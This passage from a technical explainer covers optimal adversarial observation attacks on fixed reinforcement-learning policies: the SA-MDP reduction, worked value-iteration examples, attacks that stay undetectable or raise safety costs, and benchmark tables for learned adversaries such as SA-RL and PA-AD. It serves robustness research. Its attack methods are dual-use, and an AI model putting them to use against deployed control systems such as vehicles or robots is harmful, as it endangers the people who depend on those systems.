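To prove this, take two tables U and W and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. For a fixed state s and observation ŝ, the sum inside the minimum is an average of rewards plus γ times an average of table entries. The rewards are the same for both tables and the entries differ by at most d, so the two sums differ by at most γd.

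Taking the minimum over observations preserves this bound. Let ŝ_W be the observation that attains the minimum for W. The minimum for U can't exceed the sum for U at ŝ_W, which is at most γd above the minimum for W. Swapping U and W gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two new tables differ by at most γd in every state.

By the Banach fixed-point theorem, this contraction leaves exactly one table unchanged, and applying it repeatedly converges to that table. Setting one of the two tables in the proof to the worst-case value shows that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing the error to 1% of its starting size takes at most 44 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and 459 when γ is 0.99.

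The sweeps for X and Y, starting from a table of zeros, are as follows. The adversary picks the smaller of the sums in the two middle columns.

| Sweep | If the adversary shows X | If it shows X′ | V(X) | V(Y) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −2.71 | 7.29 |
| 4 | 1.26 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −3.44 | 6.56 |
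| Limit | −5.3 | −7 | −7 | −10 | 0 |

After k sweeps, a table that starts from zero contains the worst-case values of a process that stops after k steps. With one step left, the process ends before the victim can lose any reward in Y, so the adversary shows X. With two steps left, the victim loses more by going to Y than it gains from the extra reward, so the adversary switches to X′ and keeps showing it for any larger number of steps.

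The value of X starts 7 above its limit, and the gap grows to 8 and then 8.1 before it shrinks. The contraction guarantees only that the largest error over all states shrinks. That error is in Y at the start and falls by exactly a tenth per sweep.

### The evaluation algorithm and its cost

Zhang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for evaluating a fixed policy:

1. Set V(s) to 0 for every state.
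2. Go through the states one by one. For each permitted observation ŝ in B(s), calculate the sum inside the minimum, and replace V(s) by the smallest result.
3. Record the largest change that any V(s) underwent during the sweep.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until that change is below a chosen threshold.

The output is the worst-case value of each state. In each state, the optimal adversary picks the observation that gave the smallest sum.

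The algorithm overwrites V(s) immediately instead of waiting for the sweep to finish, so the order in which it updates the states affects the intermediate numbers. Updating X before Y reproduces the table above. Updating Y first brings X to 0.29 in the second sweep. Both orders converge to the same limit.

The error in the values can be γ/(1 − γ) times as large as the change in the last sweep, which is 9 times for γ = 0.9 and 99 times for γ = 0.99. In the example, a threshold of 0.01 stops the algorithm after 45 sweeps, when the values are still off by about 0.087.

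In the form above, a sweep calculates a sum over all actions and next states for every permitted observation in every state. This takes roughly |S| × |A| multiplications per permitted observation, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The grid of 100 squares has four actions and five permitted observations per square, or 500 permitted observations in total, so a sweep takes roughly 100 × 4 × 500 = 200,000 multiplications.

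Most of this work is repetition. The sum over next states depends on the true state and the action, but not on the observation. One can calculate it once for each state and action:

q(s, a) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Each observation then requires only an average of the q values, weighted by π(a|ŝ). A sweep of the grid now takes 40,000 multiplications for the q values and 2,000 for the averages. Finding the best policy also takes 40,000 per sweep, so finding the worst attack takes about 5% more. Even if the adversary may show any state in place of any other, a sweep takes only about twice as many multiplications as in the original MDP.

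Russo and Proutiere note that the adversary's action value for showing ŝ is the negative of the victim's average action value under attack, with actions drawn from π(·|ŝ). They point out that a program learning an attack can therefore store values for the victim's actions instead of for observations, which is much simpler when there are many more states than actions.

The exact method is limited because it still needs a table with one entry per state. Hopper's state has 11 coordinates, and dividing each into just ten levels would give 100 billion states. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, a paper on efficient attacks, notes that treating the victim as part of the environment can find the optimal adversary but may become intractable in a large state space. Larger problems need neural-network adversaries, which approximate the solution.

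### What goes wrong with the victim's own action values

As a shortcut, many practical attacks use Q_π, the victim's action values without an attack, and show the victim the observation that leads it to take the action with the lowest value in the true state. In the example, this shortcut finds the optimal attack, since Q_π(X, a) is 10 and Q_π(X, b) is −7.

This shortcut is equivalent to one round of policy iteration on the adversary's MDP. Policy iteration, another standard way to solve an MDP, evaluates the current rule, switches every state to the choice that looks best under that evaluation, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If the adversary starts with the rule of always reporting the true state, the victim's value under that rule is its ordinary value V_π, and the first round of switching produces exactly the attack based on Q_π. That attack is at least as damaging as no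 attack, but policy iteration may need more rounds to reach the optimum.

Adding one state, Z, shows the difference. Action b in X now leads to Z instead of Y. In Z, action a gives a reward of 1 and returns to X, while action b gives a reward of 2 and leads to Y. The victim plays a in both X and Z when it observes the true state, but the adversary can make it play either action in each.

Without an attack, both states have a value of 10. Making the victim play b in X appears to raise its return to 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The attack based on Q_π therefore leaves the observation in X unchanged and falsifies it only in Z, which a victim starting in X never reaches, so the return from X stays at 10.

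The second round of policy iteration accounts for the lie in Z, so Z is now worth 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7 and playing b in X is worth 2 + 0.9 × (−7) = −4.3. The adversary therefore switches to lying in X as well, and a further round changes nothing. The victim gets −4.3 under the optimal attack, compared with 10 under the shortcut.

Russo and Proutiere found a difference of this kind on a 6 × 6 grid, where the victim receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches one of two opposite corners. The adversary could shift the reported position by one square. An attack that steered the victim towards the action with the lowest unattacked value lowered its returns less than the optimal attack did. This toy problem let them compute the optimal attack exactly, so neural network errors cannot explain the difference.

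### Earlier versions of the reduction

The lemma's main idea is older than the SA-MDP. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Gupta and Yang, September 2018) studies a controller that receives corrupted sensor readings. The controller follows a fixed policy that is optimal for true readings. An adversary sees the true state and replaces it with a corrupted one, possibly at random. An observer, a program between the adversary and the controller, tries to reconstruct the true state before the controller acts.

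Gupta and Yang formulate this as a zero-sum game in which the observer maximises the discounted reward and the adversary minimises it. Their theorem gives conditions under which neural networks can come close to an equilibrium. It doesn't deal separately with the adversary's best response to a fixed victim.

One of their experiments comes very close to that problem, though. They removed the observer and trained an adversary against a ready-made controller that balances a simulated pendulum on a cart. The adversary could alter one of five measurements, the sine of the pendulum's angle, by up to two standard deviations of its normal variation. Its reward was the negative of the controller's. For about 1,900 episodes the adversary had little effect, and the controller still earned almost the full 80 points per episode. The adversary then learned to make the pendulum fall.

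With no observer, this is an observation attack on a fixed victim. Gupta and Yang trained the attacker with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which makes sense only if the attacker faces something like an MDP. They used this reduction in practice, but set out the mathematics of the game instead.

Russo and Proutiere stated the reduction explicitly in July 2019. Their "attack MDP" has the same states as the original. Its actions are the observations within a distance ε of the true state, and its transition probabilities are averaged over π(·|ŝ). They also state that the attacker's and victim's values are equal up to sign, and that an attacker who knows the policy and the environment can solve the problem by value iteration or policy iteration. The paper was at first only a preprint, and they presented the work at the American Control Conference in 2021.

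Their version is broader than Lemma 1 in that the adversary's reward can be any function of the true state and the victim's action. An attacker could therefore try to lead the system to a chosen state, make its output oscillate, or waste its energy. The construction stays the same because only the reward changes.

Zhang and colleagues added a more general perturbation set, which need not be defined by a distance, and rewards that depend on the next state. They also gave the full proof, including the penalty and the contraction, and wrote out the evaluation algorithm. Their 2020 paper lists Russo and Proutiere among concurrent works and describes the attack setting as similar to its own. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues wrote that no existing attack followed such a theoretically guided framework. That claim is wrong. Russo and Proutiere had formulated the MDP and trained attacks to solve it two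 years earlier, so most of the credit for the reduction itself belongs to them.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* credits both groups and extends the result to an attacker who can alter the state, observation, action and reward in one time step. Its "meta-MDP" divides each step into four parts, one for each kind of interference, and discounts each part by the fourth root of γ. The state includes whatever has already happened in the current step, so an attacker can, for example, see which steering action the victim chose before overriding it. The attacker can forget these details when the step ends, so its memory needs don't grow with episode length.

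The meta-MDP again has a deterministic, stationary optimal policy. When the rewards take finitely many values, the size of the meta-MDP is polynomial in the size of the original problem, so an attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can compute the optimal attack in polynomial time.

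## When does the reduction hold, and what changes with memory or a limited attacker?

The proof of Lemma 1 needs three assumptions. First, the victim's policy is fixed and stationary, so the same observation always gives the same action probabilities. Second, the adversary sees the true state. Third, the limits on the adversary apply state by state, so what it may show the victim in state s doesn't depend on what it showed earlier.

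Zhang and colleagues left adversaries with memory, or with rules that change over time, to future work. When all three assumptions hold, standard MDP theory shows that such adversaries can't do better than ν*, because in a finite MDP no policy that uses the past achieves a higher expected discounted return than the best stationary one. If an assumption fails, the adversary can often restore the MDP by adding the missing information to its state, though this makes the problem larger.

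### A victim with memory

Suppose the careful driving program acts on each reading one second late. Its memory m stores the previous reading, and the program holds if m is "lane" and crosses if m is "verge". The current reading therefore determines what the car does one second from now, when it may be somewhere else, so the adversary's state has to be the pair (s, m).

| True position | Reading in memory | Next position | Best reading to show now |
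|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Lane | Lane | Verge |
| Lane | Verge | Verge | Lane |
| Verge | Lane | Verge | Lane |
| Verge | Verge | Lane | Verge |

In the lane, the adversary's best reading depends on m. If the car starts there with "lane" in memory, it stays for two seconds and then remains on the verge forever, which gives a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. An adversary that looks only at the position has four deterministic rules available. The best of them always shows "verge" and gives the victim a return of 5.74.

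McMahan, Wu and colleagues give the general construction in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*. They add the victim's memory to every state and update it whenever the victim receives an observation, acts or collects a reward. If the attacker overrides an action, the memory records the action the victim chose, not the one executed in the environment.

The adversary can track m if it knows the initial memory and the update rule, and if it sees everything that goes into the memory. It already knows the observations because it picks them, so it only needs to see the victim's actions and any rewards the victim stores. Without the update rule, it can instead keep the whole history, which grows at every step. If the memory changes at random in a way the adversary can't see, m is a hidden part of the state.

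The size of the enlarged MDP is polynomial in the sizes of the environment and the policy, but only if the policy is a table from histories to action distributions. For a victim that remembers the last five squares on a grid of 100, that table must cover 10 billion possible memories. A recurrent neural network would need an even larger table because its memory is a list of real numbers. Zhang and colleagues attacked such networks without a table. On HalfCheetah, the strongest of six kinds of attack cut the reward of an ordinary recurrent agent from 5,609 to −886, and the true worst case may be lower.

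### A limited number of attacks

Lin and colleagues (2017) allowed the attacker to alter at most Γ observations per episode, far fewer than the number of steps. This limit cannot be applied to each state separately, because an attack now may rule out one later. Adding the number of attacks left, k, to the state solves this problem. The attacker then compares two sums in each state. The sum for leaving the observation unchanged uses next-state values with k attacks left, and the sum for altering it uses values with k − 1 left.

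The example with X, Y and Z shows why k matters. A lie raises the victim's immediate reward from 1 to 2 but moves the victim from X to Z, or from Z to Y, where it loses 1 at every step.

| Attacks left | Victim's value in X | Victim's value in Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | −7 |
| 2 or more | −4.3 | −7 |

In X with one attack left, the adversary tells the truth, because lying would raise the victim's return to 11. With two left, it lies immediately, because the victim then reaches Z while the adversary still has one attack. Starting from X, allowing the adversary one attack therefore doesn't reduce the victim's return, but allowing a second reduces it by 14.3.

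The counter multiplies the number of states by k + 1, so a grid of 100 squares with up to ten attacks has 1,100 states. Since the number of attacks left never rises, the adversary can first solve the states with none left, then those with one left, and so on. The counter avoids the exponential growth that led Lin and colleagues to use a heuristic, but only where a program can list the states, which it can't do for Atari frames.

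*Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) applies dynamic programming to several attackers at once. Each attacker has its own budget for the whole game and can carry over what it doesn't use. The amount an attack uses depends on the attacker and the target. The state must include each attacker's remaining budget, so the number of budget combinations grows exponentially with the number of attackers. Three attackers with budgets of ten units each have 1,331 combinations.

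*Illusory Attacks* (2022) instead limits how statistically detectable the attack can be. Suppose the car starts in either position with equal probability and the adversary always swaps the readings. Half the time, the careful policy reads "verge", crosses, and reads "lane" from then on. The other half, it reads "lane" from the start. It would see the same sequences equally often without an attack, so the victim could detect the attack only from the missing rewards, which reduce its average return from 9.5 to 0.5.

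On this road the most damaging attack happens to be undetectable, but elsewhere an adversary may have to do less damage to stay hidden. If it only has to avoid showing impossible moves, it can add the last observation it showed and the victim's last action to its state. A limit on how often whole sequences occur is harder to handle because it constrains the adversary's entire rule and can't be expressed as a list of permitted observations.

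### An adversary that cannot see the state

If the adversary sees only part of the state, its problem becomes a POMDP. The hidden states, transitions and rewards are those of the adversary's MDP, and the actions are still the observations it shows the victim. The adversary has to act on a belief about the true state.

In this example, the victim again follows the careful policy, the car is equally likely to start in the lane or on the verge, and the adversary sees neither the position nor the rewards. Whatever observation the adversary shows, the car either holds from both positions or crosses from both, so it remains equally likely to be in either. The victim's expected return is 5 under every attack, compared with 9.5 without one and 0.5 against an adversary that sees the position. An adversary that sees the rewards but not the position can work out the position after one second, which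 lowers the expected return to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95.

An adversary that doesn't know s also doesn't know the perturbation set B(s). To be sure of staying within its limits, it can show only observations that are permitted in every state it considers possible.

### A victim that keeps learning

If the victim's policy changes on a fixed schedule, adding the current time step to the adversary's state is enough. A victim that learns from its observations is harder to handle, because a false observation affects both its next action and its later policy. The adversary's state must then include everything that determines how the victim will learn.

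*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) formulates an attack of this kind on rewards instead of observations. The attacker may change each reward by at most Δ, and tries to minimise the number of rounds where the victim's table of estimated action values does not match a target. The attacker's state contains the victim's latest state, action, next state and reward, plus the entire table.

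Formally, this is still a sequential decision problem with a Markov state, as long as the learning rule is fixed. But the table for the two-position road has four real-valued entries, so there are infinitely many states. The grid of 100 squares needs 400 entries, and a neural network can have millions of parameters. The reduction is useful because, when the victim is fixed, the adversary's problem is no harder than the victim's own. That advantage is lost once the victim learns.

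### Four kinds of attack in one MDP

McMahan and colleagues also rely on a larger state in their meta-MDP, which combines four kinds of attack. Within each time step, the attacker has these turns:

1. In s, the attacker may move the world to another state. The world then produces an observation o.
2. In (s, o), the attacker may show the victim a different observation. The victim picks an action a.
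3. In (s, o, a), the attacker may replace the action. The world produces a reward r.
4. In (s, o, a, r), the attacker may replace the reward. The attacker collects its own reward, and the world moves on.

The permitted changes can depend on everything in the brackets. Permitting no changes of a given kind disables that kind of attack. With only observation attacks left, the construction is the adversary's MDP from Lemma 1 spread over several turns. The attacker's reward can be the negative of the victim's, or 1 whenever the victim's action matches the attacker's target policy.

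The polynomial-time result depends on the number of these states. A grid with 100 squares, 100 observations, four actions and two possible rewards has 100 + 10,000 + 40,000 + 80,000 = 130,100 states. That is 1,301 times as many as in the original, but the count is a sum of products, so it grows polynomially rather than exponentially. If rewards could take any real value, the last group would be infinite, so the result requires either finitely many reward values or an attacker that does not alter rewards.

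The result also holds for several victims if the attacker treats their joint action as a single action. However, the polynomial bound is in the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of victims. Ten victims with four actions each have more than a million joint actions.

McMahan and colleagues compared three kinds of attack on a 10 × 10 grid with lava. Over 20 steps, the victim earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 whenever it entered lava. The attacker could act only in two unmonitored corners of the grid. The victim scored 3 without an attack, −100 under the optimal observation attack, and −160 under the optimal action attack. The optimal state attack, which could move the victim anywhere permitted, only reduced the score to 0. They explain that the victim leaves the lava immediately after the attacker puts it there. An observation attack does more harm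 because it makes the victim walk into the lava.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who knows the transition probabilities p and the victim's policy π can solve the MDP by planning, without interacting with the victim. An attacker who knows neither can run a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm while interfering with the victim, treating each episode as a new encounter with the same policy. McMahan and colleagues show that the number of interactions required is also polynomial in the size of the problem. Zhang and colleagues stress that an attacker who learns this way doesn't need the gradients of the victim's network, which most earlier attacks used.

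The attacker still has to see the true state, know which observations it may show, and face an unchanged victim over many episodes. Someone with a copy of the driving program and a simulator can crash the simulated car thousands of times, but someone attacking a single car on a real road can't. A polynomial bound in the number of states also doesn't help when the states are camera images, because there are far too many possible images.

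McMahan and colleagues try to remove the dependence on the number of states for linear MDPs, where p(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′), φ(s, a) is a list of d known features, and μ(s′) is a list of d numbers for each next state. Some learning algorithms for such problems have resource requirements that grow with d and not with the number of states. They claim that if the environment and the policy are both linear, so is the meta-MDP, and its dimension is at most one more than the larger of their two dimensions. McMahan and colleagues add that the adversary's MDP of Lemma 1 would not work here, because it multiplies π by p.

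Neither claim holds up. The meta-MDP copies s from one turn to the next, so two different states have no successors in common at that turn. Rows of a transition table that share no successors are linearly independent, so the dimension has to be at least the number of states. The proof checks its formula only for successors that can occur, and the same formula gives positive probability to some that can't. The adversary's MDP of Lemma 1, meanwhile, is linear for any known π:

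p̂(s′|s, ŝ) = φ̂(s, ŝ) · μ(s′), where φ̂(s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a|ŝ) φ(s, a)

The new features are averages of the old ones, so the dimension is still d, and the policy doesn't have to be linear. Observation attacks therefore preserve the linear structure in a simpler way, but only an attacker who knows π can calculate φ̂ and use this shortcut.

### Why defence is harder than attack

McMahan and colleagues model defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker then responds optimally. They prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when observation attacks are possible, and that it remains NP-hard when both sides are restricted to Markovian policies.

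The proof turns an arbitrary POMDP into a defence problem. Any POMDP can be converted into an equivalent one that is only polynomially larger and in which each state s produces a single observation o(s). The proof then lets B(s) contain only o(s), so the adversary has no choice. The best defence is therefore the best policy for the POMDP, which is NP-hard to find. The problem is hard because the victim has a poor view of the state, even when the adversary is powerless.

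Without observation attacks, the victim sees the true state when it acts, so the game becomes a turn-based game with perfect information. If the attacker only wants to minimise the victim's reward, and there are again finitely many rewards or no reward attacks, an optimal stationary defence can be computed in polynomial time. For a finite horizon, working backwards from the last step gives an optimal defence even against an attacker with other aims. On the lava grid, the resulting policy passes between the two unmonitored corners and still scores 3.

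### Attacks that raise the cost or the reward

In safe reinforcement learning, an attacker may have good reason to pursue a goal other than minimising the victim's reward. The agent there must maximise its reward while keeping an expected cost below a threshold κ. A car, for example, might earn reward for speed and incur cost for breaking the speed limit. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies one adversary that maximises the cost and another that maximises the victim's reward. Each adversary's problem is an MDP that has the transitions of Lemma 1 and differs only in what the adversary collects, so each has a deterministic optimal rule.

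Maximising the victim's reward can be an attack because the best safe policy, by definition, earns the most reward of any policy that respects the safety threshold, so a policy that earns more must break it. If false observations increase the reward of a victim that follows the best safe policy, they also make the victim unsafe. An operator who watches only for falling reward would miss the attack. The argument requires the victim to be optimal, since a suboptimal victim could gain reward and still be safe.

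Liu and colleagues tested both attacks on three simulated robots. On the Run tasks, the robots earn reward for running fast and incur cost for speeding or leaving the track. On the Circle tasks, they earn reward for running in a circle wider than the safe region. The perturbation budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other two robots. Each cell gives the average reward per episode, followed by the cost.

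| Task | No attack | Cost-maximising attack | Reward-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

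The reward-maximising attack raised both reward and cost on four of the six tasks. An attack designed to change the robot's actions as much as possible lowered the reward but often had little effect on the cost, because a robot that performs badly may never get near the danger. On Car-Circle, this second attack raised the cost less than random noise did.

Some of these results can't come from exact optimal adversaries. An exact cost-maximising adversary would cause at least as much expected discounted cost as any other, yet the reward-maximising attack caused much more than the cost-maximising attack on Ant-Run and Car-Circle. This is probably because Liu and colleagues used the shortcut based on the victim's action values without an attack. In their appendix, they treat this shortcut as the exact optimum, but the example with X, Y and Z shows that the two can differ.

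The shortcut doesn't explain why the reward-maximising attack lowered the reward on Car-Circle and Drone-Circle. With exact action values, the attack would yield at least as much discounted reward as showing the true state. But neural networks estimated those values and a gradient search picked the observations, so errors in either could have made the attack choose worse ones.

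## How is the optimal attack approximated when the states cannot be enumerated?

Value iteration stores one number per state, which is impossible for a robot whose state is a list of real numbers. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the adversary instead. Because the adversary's problem is an MDP, an algorithm that can train the victim can also train this network.

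### The training loop

The attacker starts with a frozen victim and a network with random parameters φ. It then collects a batch of experience, one time step after another:

1. The network reads the true state s and outputs a probability distribution over perturbations. The program draws a perturbation Δ from it, with one number for each coordinate of s.
2. The program adds Δ to s and projects the sum onto B(s), which means that it takes the nearest permitted observation ŝ.
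3. The victim receives ŝ and draws an action a from π(·|ŝ).
4. The simulator returns the victim's reward r and the next state s′.
5. The program stores s, Δ, −r and s′, and continues from s′.

When the batch is full, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts φ to make perturbations more likely if high totals of −r followed them. The program then collects a new batch with the adjusted network and repeats both steps for a set number of iterations.

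For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each coordinate to within ε of its true value. Suppose Hopper's normalised torso angle is 0.2 and the network outputs a perturbation of 0.12. The sum is 0.32, but with ε = 0.075 the victim sees 0.275.

Clipping makes the penalty C from Lemma 1 unnecessary, because the victim never receives a forbidden observation. The program also doesn't have to calculate the ratio in the adversary's reward, because each −r is a random draw whose expected value, given s, ŝ and s′, is that ratio.

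### Why the victim's gradients are unnecessary

The learned adversary needs only the gradients of its own network, which show how its output changes when one of the parameters φ changes. The probability of a whole run is a product of the probability of the first state and three factors for each step: ν_φ(Δ|s) for the perturbation, π(a|ŝ) for the victim's action, and p(s′|s, a) for the next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the terms with ν_φ depend on φ. The victim and the environment therefore drop out of the gradient of the adversary's expected return J:

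∇_φ J = E[ Σ_t G_t ∇_φ log ν_φ(Δ_t|s_t) ]

G_t is the sum of the adversary's discounted rewards, γ^k(−r_k), over all steps k ≥ t. The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by running the victim and averaging the results, even if the victim is a hand-written rule with no gradients.

Zhang and colleagues used PPO, which refines this formula. It compares the outcome of each perturbation with an estimate of the average outcome in that state, and limits how far one batch can change the network. If the victim had a recurrent network, they gave the adversary one too, so it could keep track of the victim's past observations.

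### What an attack result proves

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing this attack because a neural network only approximates the optimal adversary. The network may be unable to represent ν*, or training may stop at a local optimum.

The result is still informative. By definition, ν* gives the victim the lowest expected return of any rule within B, so for every other permitted rule ν

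V_π∘ν*(s) ≤ V_π∘ν(s)

The victim's expected return under any attack is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case value. If an attack cuts the return from 10 to 3, the worst case is 3 or lower. If the return stays at 10, the worst case is 10 or lower, which was already known. In the example with X, Y and Z, the attack based on unattacked action values left the victim's return at 10, while the optimal attack reduced it to −4.3. Evidence of safety requires a lower limit on the worst-case value, which must come from a mathematical certificate rather than another attack.

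### The experiment of 2021

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained some victims with ordinary PPO and others with SA-PPO, which penalises shifts in the action distribution during training. They trained 21 agents of each kind and attacked the one with median robustness, running each attack for 50 episodes.

The main baselines are two of the earlier attacks. Maximal action difference (MAD) picks the observation that changes the victim's action distribution most, whether or not the change is harmful. Robust Sarsa trains its own estimate of the victim's action values to be stable against small perturbations, then searches for the observation that leads the victim to the action with the lowest estimated value.

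| Robot | Victim | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
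| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, robust Sarsa made the robots stop, which left them a small positive reward, while the learned adversary made them run away from the goal, which gave negative returns. The SA-PPO agent on Walker2d looked almost unharmed by robust Sarsa, with a return of 3,808, but the learned adversary cut its return to 2,908.

Average return is lowest under the learned adversary in every row of this table, but in the paper's full results, robust Sarsa did more damage to five of the 28 victims. On Walker2d, for example, robust Sarsa reduced the return of one robustly trained recurrent agent to 3,239, while the learned adversary reduced it to 3,663. Robust Sarsa is a version of the shortcut that uses action values without an attack, and an optimal adversary would reduce the expected discounted return at least as much. Unless the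 difference is due to chance or to the use of undiscounted episode rewards, training did not find the optimal adversary for those five victims.

### Sampling error and the best of many adversaries

The standard error of an average over 50 episodes is the standard deviation between episodes divided by √50 (about 7.07). For the PPO agent on Ant, the standard deviation under the learned adversary was 436, so the standard error is about 62. The true expected return under that adversary is probably within about 125 of the measured average, −872.

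That uncertainty is small compared with the 1,140-point gap between the learned adversary and robust Sarsa on Ant. But for the SA-PPO agent on Hopper, the two attacks differ by only 54 points and the standard error of the learned adversary's result is 112, so the data don't show which attack was stronger.

Choosing among adversaries creates a second problem. Training outcomes depend on settings such as the learning rates, so Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries for each victim and reported the lowest average return. This is reasonable, since every adversary gives an upper limit on the worst-case value and the lowest limit is the most informative. However, it also favours adversaries whose episodes happened to go badly for the victim. If 200 adversaries were equally strong and each average had a standard error of 62, the lowest average would typically fall about 170 points below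 their true expected return, and could even fall below the victim's worst-case value. Running the chosen adversary again on fresh episodes removes this bias.

The results also depend on the effort spent on each attack. Zhang and colleagues tried only 30 settings for robust Sarsa, which gave it fewer chances of a low return. The same attack can also give different results when another group runs it. Qiaoben and colleagues ran the learned attack on Ant, using the agents Zhang and colleagues had released, and reported a return of −493 rather than the original −872.

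### Searching over shifted policies

The learned adversary has to choose a number for every coordinate of the observation, which means 11 numbers for Hopper, 111 for Ant, and more than 6,000 for an Atari game, where the observation is an image. It has to learn which of these thousands of choices helped from a single reward per time step. Russo and Proutiere reduced the image to a few features before training their attacker, but finding suitable features takes expert knowledge.

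*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* makes use of the fact that the victim usually has far fewer actions than the observation has coordinates. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, and Ant's action consists of eight numbers. All damage passes through the victim's action distribution, so the adversary can first decide how to shift that distribution and then look for an observation that produces the shift. The method, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), divides the work between two programs:

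1. The director, a neural network, reads the true state and proposes a direction in which to shift the victim's action distribution.
2. The actor searches B(s) for the observation that shifts the distribution as far as possible in that direction.
3. The victim acts on this observation, and the director learns from the negated reward.

Only the director learns by trial and error. The actor uses the victim's gradients, so PA-AD, unlike the 2021 attack, requires access to the victim's network.

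The actor can always make the largest permitted shift in the victim's action probabilities because, in a given state, the victim's expected return is an average of action values weighted by π(a|ŝ). The return therefore changes at a constant rate as probability moves from one action to another, so if a small shift helps the adversary, the largest permitted shift in the same direction helps it most. For example, if the driving program holds with probability 0.9 in the lane and an adversary swaps all its later readings, each 0.1 of probability moved from holding to crossing lowers the program's expected return by about 0.16.

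If the victim always takes its preferred action, the director chooses a target action instead of a direction. The actor then searches for the observation that makes the victim prefer that action by the widest margin or, if the victim is a robot, take an action as close to it as possible.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that the best director produces an optimal adversary in a finite MDP if the actor solves its search exactly. In practice, the actor's search is approximate and the director is a neural network, so PA-AD is not guaranteed to find the optimal attack either.

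The smaller search makes a large difference on Atari games. The victims in this table are DQN agents, which learn a value for each action and take the action with the highest value. Both attacks had the same number of training steps.

| Game | Budget ε | No attack | 2021 attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 43,615 | 0 |
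| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 9 |

On Pong, PA-AD forced the agent to the lowest possible score. Someone who had tried only the 2021 attack with the same budget might have concluded that the agent was safe. The budget is about a twentieth of one brightness level. An 8-bit image can't store a change that small, so a real attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the victim's software.

PA-AD also lowered returns more than the 2021 attack on most of the simulated robots. The PPO agent's return on Ant fell to −2,580, and the SA-PPO agent's return on Walker2d fell to 1,042, compared with 2,908 under the 2021 attack. PA-AD was weaker on HalfCheetah, where the PPO agent's return was −356, compared with −660 under the 2021 attack.

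Qiaoben and colleagues instead first train a separate policy to earn as little reward as possible in the environment, without involving the victim. During the attack, they use gradients to find the observation that makes the victim act most like this "deceptive" policy. This reduced the victim's return to 112 on Hopper and −841 on Ant, compared with 637 and −493 in their run of the 2021 attack. On HalfCheetah, the 2021 attack was stronger.

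This two-stage attack ignores the perturbation budget when it chooses its target. If no permitted observation can make the victim imitate the deceptive policy, the closest imitation may not be the most harmful behaviour the attacker could cause. For example, a policy that drives straight into a wall is a poor target if the attacker can only make the car steer slightly to one side. Qiaoben and colleagues therefore claim an advantage only at an appropriate noise level.

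### Which attack is strongest now?

The strongest attack varies in recent evaluations, where the 2021 attack is called SA-RL. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), SA-RL was stronger against an ordinary PPO agent on Hopper, reducing its score to 79, compared with 823 under PA-AD. On Walker2d, PA-AD was stronger, reducing the PPO agent's score to 336, compared with 719 under SA-RL.

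The strength of a learned attack also depends on the algorithm that trains the adversary. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) attacked victims trained with SAC, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. An ordinary SAC agent on Ant had a return of 6,583 without an attack. SA-RL reduced it to −725 when PPO trained the adversary, and to −1,953 when SAC did. For one robustly trained agent, the PPO-trained adversary was stronger, with a return of 1,738 under its attack compared with 4,710 under the SAC-trained adversary's. A gradient attack on that agent's action values reduced the return to 1,487, lower than any learned adversary did, though 20 episodes are too few to separate 1,487 from 1,738.

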